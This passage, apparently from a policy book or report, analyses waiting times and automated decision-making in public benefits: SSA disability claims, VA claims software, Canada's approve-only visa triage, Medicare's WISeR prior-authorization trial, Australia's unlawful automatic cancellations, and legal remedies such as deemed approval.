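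Applicants waited 14.1 months on average, including appeals. Multiplying the monthly effect by 14.1 gives a loss of 6.7 percentage points in employment and $1,875 a year in earnings, which is large for a group that earned $4,063 a year on average. That multiplication is the weakest step in the study, because it extends an effect measured from differences of weeks between examiners to a wait of more than a year, and the fourteenth month of waiting may do more or less damage than the fourth.

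The study can't show whether delay kills people, because it leaves out about 108,000 applicants who died within two years of their first decision. It measures lost work, and at least some of that loss comes from SSA's rule against working during the wait. SSA could therefore reduce the harm from waiting, without deciding cases faster, by letting applicants try a job without risking their claims. Autor and colleagues suggest changes of this kind.

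More recent research has measured the effects of the payments. In 2021, Manasi Deshpande, Tal Gross and Yalun Su compared applicants on either side of the ages at which SSA's rules become more lenient, and found that an award reduced bankruptcies and foreclosures. In 2023, Alexander Gelber and colleagues found that larger disability payments reduced deaths among poorer recipients, with no clear effect among better-off ones. Neither study measured the effects of delay. But if money prevents some deaths among people who already receive benefits, years without any money probably cause some.

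### Finding the likely approvals first

SSA has a cheap way to shorten the wait for some people. Its Quick Disability Determination process, which began in New England in 2006 and went nationwide in 2008, uses a statistical model to score each electronic application. A high score means SSA is very likely to approve the claim and can easily get the medical evidence. State offices handle high-scoring applications first. A person still makes the decision, and a claim that turns out to be difficult goes back to the ordinary queue.

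The model's mistakes do little harm. If it gives a weak claim a high score, an examiner loses some time. If it misses a strong claim, the applicant waits as long as she would have without the model. SSA doesn't deny anyone because of a low score, so the model doesn't need to be nearly as accurate as it would if it decided claims.

Taking easy cases first can also shorten the average wait without adding staff. Suppose an examiner has two claims, one that takes nine hours and one that takes an hour. If she starts with the long one, she finishes them after nine and ten hours, an average of 9.5. If she starts with the short one, she finishes them after one and ten hours, an average of 5.5, but the person with the difficult claim waits an hour longer. In a real office, that person may have back pain and few medical records, and many easier claims could go ahead of hers.

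The backlog of first-time disability claims fell from 1.27 million in June 2024 to about 830,000 in March 2026, which means SSA closed about 21,000 more claims a month than it received. Quick determinations are unlikely to explain the fall, since SSA had already been using them for more than fifteen years when the backlog peaked. SSA received about 195,000 applications a month in 2019, so an 11 per cent rise in decisions or an 11 per cent drop in applications would be enough to produce that gap. The two totals are not enough to tell which happened, or whether faster decisions were also good ones.

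The backlog of first decisions can shrink without people waiting less overall. SSA approved about a third of the 2005 applicants at first but more than two-thirds in the end, so about half of those who eventually got benefits were refused at first. An office can clear its backlog by refusing doubtful claims quickly, but the applicants who appeal then wait in the appeals queue. Judging the fall in the backlog since 2024 therefore also requires the approval rate and the number of pending appeals.

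### Faster decisions for veterans

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays monthly compensation for illness or injury connected with military service, has cut its waits by more. The War Horse, a military news site, reported in May 2026 that the average wait had dropped from about five months at the start of 2025 to under three. U.S. Medicine puts it at 77 days. VA's backlog, which includes only claims pending for more than 125 days, fell from more than 400,000 in 2024 to below 76,000.

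Paul Shute, who used to direct VA's benefits automation, told The War Horse that collecting and digesting evidence took up about 86 per cent of the time a claim was pending. VA therefore automated that part with its Automated Decision Support software, which searches a veteran's files and prepares a summary sheet. A staff member then makes the decision. VA now uses the software for more than 170 diagnostic codes. Asked in Congress whether software might refuse veterans, VA's Margarita Devlin replied that automation "will not deny a claim", according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*.

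That is a limited reassurance, because if the software overlooks a hospital record, the official sees a sheet without it and may conclude that no such record exists. A state makes a similar mistake in Medicaid renewals when it treats "not confirmed" as "not eligible". Jason Anderson, a former VA claims rater, said the tool made him faster but was "really hit or miss", and that he often had to find what it had missed.

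Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, reported in November that VA employees blamed the department's automation software for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Staff who use the software every day are well placed to describe how it goes wrong, but they see few claims handled without it, so they are less able to judge whether it has raised the error rate across the department.

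VA publishes accuracy rates based on a sample of each rater's claims. Staff decided about 97 per cent of individual medical issues correctly in spring 2022, and VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, says the rate had dropped to 90 per cent by the end of the Biden administration. In May 2026 it was back to about 94 per cent, still below the target of 98, and the rate for whole claims was 84 per cent. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) gives similar figures from a hearing in April. The issue and claim rates are consistent because most claims cover several issues. If staff get each issue right 94 per cent of the time, they get every issue in a three-issue claim right 0.94³, or 83 per cent, of the time.

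These figures don't clearly show that automation made decisions less accurate. As VA extended the software to more conditions, accuracy first fell and then partly recovered. Between 2021 and 2024, VA also hired more than 10,000 claims processors, who needed time to learn the job, and in 2025 it raised mandatory overtime to 25 hours a month. Either change could have caused mistakes. But the May figures are too old to rule out a rise in mistakes by November. VA could find out whether automation affects accuracy by giving staff a random selection of claims without the summary sheet and comparing the results.

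Slaven's defence is that accuracy was below target for years and has improved under President Trump. Devlin adds that veterans still appeal about 11 per cent of decisions, as before. But VA processed three million claims in fiscal 2025, so that rate means about 330,000 appeals. Even at a steady rate, appeals can overwhelm the people who hear them if the number of decisions grows. Katz (2026), in *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, reports that the number of pending "higher-level reviews", in which VA looks at a claim a second time, has doubled since Trump took office, so some of the waiting has evidently moved to these reviews.

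Katz also describes Paul Rushing, an Army veteran who had a stroke at 54. VA denied his claim, saying a doctor had found no link to his service, though his doctor had never considered the question. The letter mentioned medical problems he didn't have. Rushing suspects that someone pasted in text from another veteran's file, which a hurried employee could do without automation.

### What the inspector general found

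VA's inspector general has examined the automation several times. Its *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) reported that an early version for high blood pressure claims missed relevant evidence and picked up false evidence, which led to inaccurate decisions. VA then made changes, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025.

Benefits for the families of veterans who died from service-related conditions work differently. Software reads the application and the death certificate, applies fixed rules, and can approve a claim and authorise payment without human review. If it can't approve the claim, it sends it to staff. This is *approve-only automation*, in which software may grant a request but only a person may refuse it. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimated that at least 8,000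 of 8,100 automated decisions over twelve months had a legal or procedural defect.

In most cases, however, the evidence supported the award, and many of the defects were in the written explanation. At least 2 per cent of the decisions led to improper payments, which totalled at least $2.7 million, or very roughly $17,000 for each of those decisions. VA must list the findings in a claimant's favour, and those findings bind later officials, so a widow whose letter omits them may have a harder time in a future dispute. A check of 20 decisions from autumn 2025 found the same faults, since a defective rule produces the same error every time. VA OIG also found that VA's quality checks were less rigorous for automated claims than for others, and that VA had not fully explained to Congress that software was approving claims by itself. VA accepted one of the three recommendations outright and the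 other two with reservations.

The inspector general also found plenty of human error, and sending a case to a person doesn't help much if that person ignores a correct warning from the software. The claims system warns staff when a decision seems to break a rule, but they can override the warning. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimated that they did so 50,800 times in six months of 2024. Of the 26,600 overrides in two categories, 37 per cent were unwarranted or lacked a proper justification.

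VA OIG (2026) reviewed cuts to disability compensation and found that staff had closed some cases without making a final decision on the reduction. The higher payments continued by default, costing at least $964,000 a month until someone corrects the errors. Nobody went without money, but a case closed by mistake drops out of the backlog, so staff no longer see it in their queue.

### A holding cost in dollars

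Autor and colleagues' results make it possible to put a rough price on a month of waiting for Disability Insurance. Each month of delay reduced earnings by $133 in the third year after the first decision. Assume the loss was the same in the second year and half as large in each of the fourth, fifth and sixth. The total is then

2 × $133 + 3 × $66.50 ≈ $465,

or about $107 for each week of waiting. At 2026 prices it would be roughly half as much again.

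An applicant who will eventually win also has to live without the benefit while she waits. Suppose the benefit is $1,500 a month and she applies after the five-month waiting period has passed. She borrows that amount each month at 2 per cent monthly interest and repays it from her arrears. After *T* months she has borrowed $1,500 × *T*, so waiting one more month costs her another $30 × *T* in interest, ignoring interest on the interest. The waits in this table are the averages that Autor and colleagues report.

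| Length of wait so far | Lost earnings | Interest | Cost of one more month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (approved at the first decision) | $465 | $108 | $573 |
| 14.1 months (all applicants) | $465 | $423 | $888 |
| 28.7 months (those who contest the first decision) | $465 | $861 | $1,326 |

The holding cost more than doubles between the first row and the last, so the single figure in Saketos and colleagues' queueing rule would understate it for the longest waits. The housing benefit example also ignored the harm that waiting does to ineligible people. An applicant whom SSA will refuse still stays out of work to protect her claim. The evidence that this lowers her later earnings is weak, though a reduction is plausible.

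The estimate is crude. It leaves out illness, lost homes and any deaths that delay causes, and it treats a dollar of lost wages as a dollar of harm, although some applicants might have damaged their health by working. It can still inform decisions about staffing. Examiners in the study decided an average of 145 cases a year, so if employing one more costs $100,000 a year, each extra decision costs about $690. As long as there is a backlog, each extra decision keeps it one case shorter. That prevents about $465 a month in lost earnings alone, enough to cover the cost of the decision in about six weeks.

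An agency could misuse such a figure to justify speed regardless of errors, so it also needs to know how much longer a wrong refusal makes people wait. VA shortened its average wait by about two months. Suppose that a veteran who is wrongly refused waits another 12 months for a successful appeal, and that one who gives up loses 20 years of payments. If everyone who is wrongly refused appeals, the faster process reduces the total months eligible veterans go unpaid as long as it wrongly refuses less than an extra 17 per cent of them. If one in ten gives up instead, the limit falls to about 6 per cent, and if one in three does, to about 2 per cent. VA's 11 per cent appeal rate isn't enough to tell which of these assumptions is closest, because the veterans who didn't appeal include both those who accepted a correct decision and those who gave up on a wrong one.

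## Letting software approve while people decide refusals: Medicare, Australia and Canada

The software that approves American survivors' claims can't refuse them. Other agencies and several legislatures have adopted this design, mostly because a wrong refusal hurts someone with little money or poor health, while a wrong approval costs a large fund little.

### Why only refusals need a person

The housing benefit example supports only part of that argument. Even when applicants received no payment while they waited, its arithmetic allowed the software to refuse anyone whose chance of being eligible was below 3.8 per cent. If an applicant has a 2 per cent chance of being eligible, refusing her has an expected loss of 24, while deferring her case to an official has an expected loss of 43, which is 19 more.

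A ban on software refusals makes more sense if the agency can't trust the 2 per cent figure. If the true figure is 5 per cent, refusing costs 60 and deferring costs 47.5, so an official should see her case after all. To tell 2 per cent from 5 per cent, the agency would have to check several hundred similar cases by hand, and it may not have that many if the cases are unusual. Software can also report a low chance because a record is missing, and an official could ask her about the missing record.

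An agency also has to review a sample of its approvals, because people appeal against wrong refusals but hardly anyone reports a mistake in their own favour. VA's inspector general did this with survivors' claims.

The design doesn't deal with waiting. If applicants get nothing by default until a decision is made, waiting can leave them as badly off as a refusal would, even if the software never refuses anyone.

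### The law on automated refusals

California put the approve-only rule into insurance law in 2024. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified professional may do so. Without the ban on delay, an insurer could comply by having its software leave doubtful requests undecided. State law also gives insurers five business days to answer an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. Texas and Arizona passed their own restrictions on automated refusals in 2025.

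A doctor's signature on a refusal may not mean that the doctor reviewed the claim. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a file. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and applied only after treatment, so it denied nobody care.

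Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions, in insurance and other fields, if they have legal or similarly significant effects, according to HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025). Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 22 treats approvals and refusals alike, whereas the 1995 directive that the regulation replaced allowed an automated decision about a contract if it granted the person's request. Germany still has a similar rule for insurance claims. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of permitted cases, which would let a company automate a decision about a contract even if a person could have made it.

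Britain loosened its version on 5 February 2026. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, British law previously prohibited such decisions with narrow exceptions, but now generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. These include telling people about the decision, letting them contest it and having a person intervene if they ask. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. On 31 March, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, opened a consultation on its guidance.

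This is close to the opposite of approve-only automation. Software may refuse an applicant, and a person reviews her case only if she objects. She goes without the money in the meantime, and experience with Medicaid renewals suggests that many eligible people never send in the paperwork.

Both sets of rules apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so they offer little to people like the parents whose Child Benefit was suspended manually by HMRC staff.

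### Visitor visas in Canada

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, began using approve-only automation in 2018 for online visitor-visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 it extended the system to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada. The model combines rules written by experienced officers with patterns found in past decisions, and sorts applications into tiers. It finds applicants in the most routine tier eligible, which means roughly that they are genuine visitors who will leave on time. Before they get a visa, an officer must still check that they are admissible, for example that they have no serious criminal record. Officers decide both eligibility and admissibility for everyone else, and only an officer can refuse an application.

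IRCC reported in 2022 that this let it assess the eligibility of routine applications 87 per cent faster. Eligibility is only one step, and applicants must also give fingerprints and wait for the admissibility check. If eligibility accounts for a third of an applicant's wait, the whole wait gets 29 per cent shorter.

Refusal rates can mislead as well. Suppose officers used to approve 60 of every 100 applications. If the model passes 30 of those 60, officers see the other 70 and refuse 40 of them. Their refusal rate rises from 40 to 57 per cent, although the same people get visas. The rate for all applications avoids this problem, but government policy affects it too. According to departmental figures published by the *Toronto Star*, Canada refused about 54 per cent of visitor-visa applications in 2024, compared with about 40 per cent in 2023. The model was in use in both years, so the increase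 is more likely due to the government's effort to reduce the number of temporary residents.

Some applicants probably wait longer than others, because the model classes an application as routine only if it resembles those that officers approved before. The application of a businessman who has visited Canada five times easily fits that pattern, but that of a first-time applicant from a country whose citizens Canada has often refused may not, even if her own case is strong. If officers were too harsh on applicants from her country in the past, the model won't refuse her for it, but it will leave her in the slower queue.

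There is little public evidence on how much longer applicants wait when the model does not pass them. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) keeps the detailed rules confidential, partly so that applicants can't tailor their answers to them, and its published processing times don't separate applications by tier. IRCC sends a random sample of routine applications to officers to see whether they agree with the model, which can reveal wrong approvals. To find out whether the model unfairly delays some nationalities, IRCC would have to examine the applications the model did not pass and count, by country, how many officers then approved without difficulty.

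### Medicare's trial of advance approval

Medicare, the American public insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, has traditionally paid for most procedures without advance approval. On 1 January 2026 CMS started a six-year trial of advance approval, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, counts 13 services that need approval because the government considers them prone to fraud or misuse. They include steroid injections into the spine, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. A doctor may treat the patient without requesting approval, but Medicare then reviews the claim before paying, and the clinic may get nothing.

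Six technology companies handle the requests, one in each state. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS invited them to use artificial intelligence and machine learning, but that it requires a human clinician to review every refusal. New Jersey's contractor, Genzeon, was supposed to give an initial decision within three days.

The companies earn a share of the savings, and the Government Accountability Office found that their pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim". A company therefore earns nothing from an approval. It loses its payment for a refusal if the patient wins an appeal, and poor scores on quality measures also reduce its pay. Both penalties are deterrents, but the first works only against refusals that patients contest. Read literally, the auditors' phrase would also cover a request that a patient gave up on after a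 long delay, and that patient would have no decision to appeal.

CMS has a reasonable case for checking these treatments. It cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is wasted, and says the trial will save money and protect patients from unsafe or unneeded care. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) is otherwise hostile to the trial, but it includes the supporting argument that traditional Medicare gives doctors a reason to order more services by paying them for each one. An unnecessary spinal injection can injure a patient, so going without one is sometimes better.

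The patients in Tahir's June 2026 report had a different complaint. For years, Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, has driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter to get an injection for his back pain. In February his clinic unexpectedly told him he needed approval first. He went home, came back about a month later and got the injection. Nobody had refused him anything, but he spent ten hours on the road instead of five and had another month of pain. The clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and he didn't go.

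A lawsuit has since revealed some of the causes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March for its records. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, published about 1,000 pages of them for the foundation and concluded that the trial had caused widespread delays and refusals and reports of harm to patients. The foundation opposes the trial, but Muoio (2026), in *Delays, tech failures abound in CMS' WISeR AI prior auth pilot*, writing for the trade press, also found late approvals and poor communication in the documents. Hanson describes letters, released in October, in which CMS itself complained to four of the six companies:

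| State and company | What CMS wrote in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| New Jersey, Genzeon | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Arizona, Zyter | The company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Washington, Virtix Health | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and the pattern of refusals raised questions |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | The online portal had missed an extended deadline |

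Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews. That may be true, but it wouldn't have helped the patients. If a reviewer approves an injection but nobody sends the letter, the clinic doesn't know and the patient still has no appointment. The default stays in effect for her until the decision reaches her doctor. A rule about who may refuse can't prevent this delay, and a deadline prevents it only if it covers the letter's arrival.

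Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had dealt with most of the causes. All these letters date from the first three months, when a new system is likely to be at its worst, and Hanson points out that they don't show whether any patient lost necessary care. The delays continued after those months in at least one state. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals said that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Sixteen is a small number and hospitals dislike the extra paperwork, but exaggeration is unlikely to explain such a large change.

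Few later figures are available. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, reports that the lawsuit revealed 5,944 refusals and a wait of 83 days, against Genzeon's target of three. The refusal count leaves out people like Curry. Judging whether the companies refused too readily would also require the number of requests and the share of refusals that patients overturned.

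The trial may not last its full six years. A House committee approved a ban on funding it in June, though the Senate voted 46–50 in July against considering its repeal. Current government funding expires on 11 December 2026, so Congress could stop the trial in the next spending bill.

### Australia's automatic cancellations

Australia did roughly the reverse of approve-only automation, because officials established the facts and software imposed the penalty. To receive unemployment benefit, Australians must apply for jobs, go to appointments and complete other tasks. Since 2018 the government has enforced these duties through the Targeted Compliance Framework. A private employment company, called a provider, gives job seekers a demerit if they miss a task without a valid reason. After five demerits they may enter the "Penalty Zone", where the first failure costs them one week's payment and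 the second costs two weeks'. The third ends their payment, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

Until April 2022, officials had to impose the penalty if the job seeker had no reasonable excuse. Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law so that officials could consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for instance if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up in the afternoon.

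The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that, in practice, officials at Services Australia, which pays benefits, still considered only whether the excuse was reasonable. If an official decided that it wasn't and recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the payment at once. In this way, 964 people had unlawfully lost their payments by July 2024.

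The officials did not use their discretion because neither their instructions nor the software gave them a point at which to do so. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework, had intended the new wording to match existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automated process worked. The lawyers, who had never designed the new wording to support automation, assumed that the policy staff understood it. Services Australia did ask about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet, but DEWR assured it that processes would stay the same, and it raised no further concerns. Later quality checks missed the error because both agencies assumed that the automated step was lawful.

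Outside lawyers raised the problem with DEWR in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024, and stopped the cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped immediately, but thought it had no good reason to continue after March. While DEWR was uncertain about the law, it kept cancelling by default, so job seekers bore the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

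Stopping sooner would have cost the government little. The computer made 985 unlawful cancellations in 27 months, about 36 a month, and each saved the government roughly A$1,450, judging by the compensation it later paid. At that rate, a ten-month pause would have cost about A$530,000, even if every cancellation had been lawful. The Point (2026) reports that the government has since set aside A$44 million to repair the wider system, pay for human decision-makers and compensate people.

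A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), describes who lost money. First Nations people were 46 per cent of those affected but about 16 per cent of the people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. By December 2025, 604 people had received an average of A$1,445, or about four weeks' benefit. Anyone who also had to borrow money or pay late fees had to claim separately, and people DEWR had turned down had to find evidence from up to three years earlier. The Ombudsman called this unfair because the government had made the mistake.

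### The remedies of 2026

According to DEWR's list, it paused the other reductions and cancellations one type at a time between July 2024 and July 2025. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026), Simon Duggan, who heads the department, promised that the penalties for persistent failures would stay paused until human decision-making was in place. He now expects that early in 2027. Duggan told senators that the delay was due to changes in computer systems and procedures and the need to train staff, according to Shepparton News. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) says the new decision-makers will have to consider circumstances such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness. DEWR switched the cancellations off in a day, but will have taken more than two years to build the human step that the law has required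 since 2022.

On 26 October 2026 DEWR restarted two kinds of decision after changing and testing its systems. One cancels payments to people who don't get back in touch within four weeks of a suspension, and it may affect far more people than the provision the Ombudsman investigated. The second report cites a *Guardian* analysis that put the number of unlawful cancellations at more than 300,000, though the Ombudsman didn't rule on that figure. DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation in October. It has also consulted on a draft Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for automated decisions that Parliament ordered in 2022.

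These remedies focus on reductions and cancellations, but suspensions also leave people without money. ACOSS (2025), the national body for Australian welfare charities, says nearly 240,000 people have their payments suspended every three months. Critics quoted by The Point argue that extra officials will not help these people, because it is the private providers who suspend their payments.

The figures support them. The 985 cancellations come to about 110 a quarter, or about 3,100 days of lost payment at four weeks each. Suspensions would total 240,000 days even if they lasted only a day on average. A suspended person usually gets the money back, so a day of suspension does less harm than a day of lost payment, but the cancellations would matter more only if it did less than a seventieth as much. The Ombudsman recommended that job seekers in the Penalty Zone should ideally have five days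 to explain themselves before an automatic suspension, a shorter version of the month's notice HMRC now gives.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

Approve-only automation works only as well as the people who decide the refusals. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) summarise research on how people use advice from algorithms in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology and a group of benefits advocates. They find that people struggle to judge how accurate the advice is, even after training, and often follow bad advice despite evidence against it.

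The studies behind this summary are more mixed than it suggests. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2022, and found no sign that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert who gave the same advice. In one experiment, people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. That pattern did not appear among civil servants, whom the researchers tested soon after a national scandal over discriminatory benefit checks. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to judge imaginary defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, especially if they saw it before forming their own opinion.

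Evidence from real agencies is also mixed. Poland used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined their help, and clerks changed the category in fewer than one case in a hundred. They were short of time, and some feared having to justify a change to their managers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault made a child-protection tool show wrong risk scores for some calls. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about the families and used it.

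The Ombudsman's second report contains some of the best figures on what officials find when they look again. Here they were checking decisions by providers, not by software:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Services Australia discussed alleged failures in the Penalty Zone with the job seeker (18,170 cases) | Overturned 27% |
| Services Australia assessed whether job seekers could do the tasks set for them (3,820 cases) | Found 51% not capable |
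| DEWR checked recorded failures from the files | Removed 17–19% |

In 60 per cent of the cases where Services Australia found someone not capable, the main reason was something the job seeker had not disclosed before, so rereading the file would not have revealed it. The reasons for the 27 per cent include illness, a family crisis and confusion about the date or place of an appointment, which suggests that a conversation is better than a desk review. The table doesn't prove this, because the checks covered different cases.

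DEWR planned to compensate only people whose payments an official would have left in place after properly weighing their circumstances. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, or about two-thirds. Reviewers may be more lenient in hindsight and under an Ombudsman's scrutiny. Even so, DEWR in effect conceded that an official exercising proper discretion would not have made most of the cancellations.

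The housing benefit figures show how many errors a review must catch to justify its cost. Suppose the software marks 100 people as probably ineligible and is wrong about 20 of them. Reviewing all 100 costs 4,000 in officials' time, at 40 each, and preventing a wrong refusal saves 1,200. Leaving aside the harm of the wait, the review is worthwhile if officials catch at least four of the 20 errors. An official who telephones each applicant could probably do that. The Polish clerks might not have, and a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on each case certainly wouldn't. If the software is wrong about only three people in 100, even a perfect reviewer can't save enough to cover the cost.

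An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding test cases with known mistakes. The share of recommendations that reviewers change is a poor substitute, because a low rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. A high rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching errors either, since VA's staff overrode many correct warnings. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want staff to have the time and authority to overrule the software. A clerk who has to justify changing a recommendation but not accepting it will probably accept too many.

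### The people left in the queue

Critics of approve-only automation object that it helps people with simple lives and complete records and leaves everyone else waiting. A woman with three casual jobs and a recent move has to wait in a queue, although she may need the money more than a man with one employer who gets an answer in seconds.

Whether her wait gets longer depends on what the agency does with the time it saves. The officials can decide 12 cases an hour and receive ten, so the mean wait is 30 minutes. Suppose half of the ten are easy and take 2.5 minutes each, while the other half take 7.5. If software approves the easy ones, officials receive only the five harder cases an hour. They can decide eight of these an hour, so by the same queue formula the mean wait falls to 1 / (8 − 5) of an hour, or 20 minutes.

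The officials are now busy 63 per cent of the time instead of 83, and a manager may decide that there are too many of them. If the agency cuts staff until the rest are as busy as before, they can decide six cases an hour and the wait rises to 1 / (6 − 5), or one hour. The same software helps even the people it can't approve if the agency keeps its staff, but doubles their original wait if the agency makes these cuts. The average over all applicants would still be 30 minutes after the cuts, so an agency that published only the average would show no change.

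Being left in the queue can also affect the decision. Suppose 70 of every 100 applicants are eligible and the software approves 50 of those 70. Only 20 of the remaining 50 applicants are eligible, so officials refuse most of the cases they see and may come to expect a refusal. That expectation is fair to some applicants, because the software had a good reason not to approve them. But it may have passed over the woman with three jobs only because her records were incomplete, which has no bearing on whether she qualifies.

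An agency can limit this effect by mixing a random share of the software's approvals, unmarked, into the officials' work. Officials then can't assume that a file reached them because the software didn't approve it. Canada already sends its officers a sample of routine applications to check the model. That sample could also serve this purpose with little extra work, if officers didn't know which applications were in it.

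The objection is weaker as an argument for abandoning the design. If officials decided every case, the woman with three jobs would wait behind the man with one employer, and both would wait about half an hour. Sending his case to an official wouldn't help her, because it would take up time the official could spend on hers. The stronger demand is that the agency keep enough staff for the people its software can't approve and publish their waiting times separately. Some laws go further and grant a request if the authority misses its deadline, which gives the agency a reason not to neglect the slowest cases.

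## What happens when the deadline passes: provisional payment and deemed approval

When an agency is slow to decide, the applicant usually waits without money while the agency loses nothing. The law can shift some of the burden of delay to the agency. It can require a *provisional payment*, which the agency makes before it has settled whether the applicant is eligible. It can also provide for *deemed approval*, under which a request counts as granted once the agency has missed its deadline.

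### Two American rulings on stopping benefits

In the late 1960s New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before it stopped their payments. They could send a senior official a written statement but could not speak to him. If he agreed with the caseworker, the payments stopped, and only then could the recipient ask for a full hearing. State rules required that hearing within 10 working days and a decision within 12 more, but the authorities admitted they didn't meet these deadlines. The city stopped paying Juan DeJesus because he refused counselling for drug addiction, though he said he didn't use drugs. It restored his payments the day after he sued.

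DeJesus was one of 20 people whose lawsuits led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The justices ruled 5–3 that before the city stopped paying, it had to hold a hearing where the recipient could speak, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. The dispute was about who went without money until a full hearing, not whether recipients should eventually get one. Justice William Brennan wrote that stopping the payments could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and that the search for food and shelter would make it harder for him to fight the decision. Brennan accepted that the city would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but thought prompt hearings could limit the loss.

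Justice Hugo Black predicted in dissent that the ruling would hurt the poor. He reasoned that a government that could not easily stop paying someone would investigate exhaustively before it started, and needy applicants would get nothing in the meantime. The early figures don't support him. The main federal welfare programme had about 6 million recipients when he wrote and about 11 million by the mid-1970s. However, other court rulings and a campaign by welfare-rights groups also raised the number, and a count of recipients doesn't measure how long applicants waited. Black was right that the ruling protected only people who already had a benefit. Medicaid's 30-day notice has the same limit now.

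In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court reached the opposite result for disability benefits. A state agency had concluded from medical reports and a questionnaire that George Eldridge was no longer disabled. SSA stopped his payments and offered him a hearing afterwards, although a decision typically took more than a year. Six justices to two found this constitutional. Justice Lewis Powell's opinion told courts to weigh three factors, and they still use them:

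- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Powell thought each factor weaker for Eldridge than for a welfare recipient. Disability benefits do not depend on need, so a worker who loses them may have savings or be able to claim welfare. Officials also decide disability claims largely from doctors' reports, which they can judge on paper more safely than a dispute about whether someone is telling the truth. Brennan, now in dissent, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their house and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

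The test compares two defaults, continuing or stopping payment until a hearing that takes place either way. Powell put no numbers into it, but the break-even limit used earlier for Child Benefit, *p* / (1 − *p*) where *p* is the ineligible share, is a simple version. The two sides in *Mathews* disagreed about the error rate. Judges had reversed 58.6 per cent of the decisions that people took as far as a hearing, but only 3.3 per cent of all decisions to end benefits. To justify continued payment, a delayed dollar would have to do about $29 of harm if 3.3 per cent of decisions were wrong, but only 71 cents of harm if 58.6 per cent were. Neither figure is the true rate, because the lower one counts everyone who gave up before a hearing as correctly refused and the higher one covers only those who persisted.

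Congress later changed the default that the court had allowed. Starting in 1981, SSA reviewed disability cases aggressively and ended benefits for hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom won them back on appeal. Since 1983, people in Eldridge's position can choose to keep their payments until a judge decides. If they lose, SSA can ask for the money back, but it may waive the debt if they appealed in good faith.

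### Deemed approval in German health insurance

Germany's public health insurers must approve some treatments and equipment, such as wheelchairs, before they pay. Since 2013, section 13(3a) of Book V of the Social Code has given an insurer three weeks to decide, or five if it asks the Medical Service, a body of expert assessors, for an opinion. If the insurer needs longer, it must tell the patient why before the deadline. If it gives no adequate reason, the treatment counts as approved. Deutscher Bundestag (2022), a decision of the German parliament's petitions committee, describes the rule's purpose as putting pressure on insurers and speeding up their procedures.

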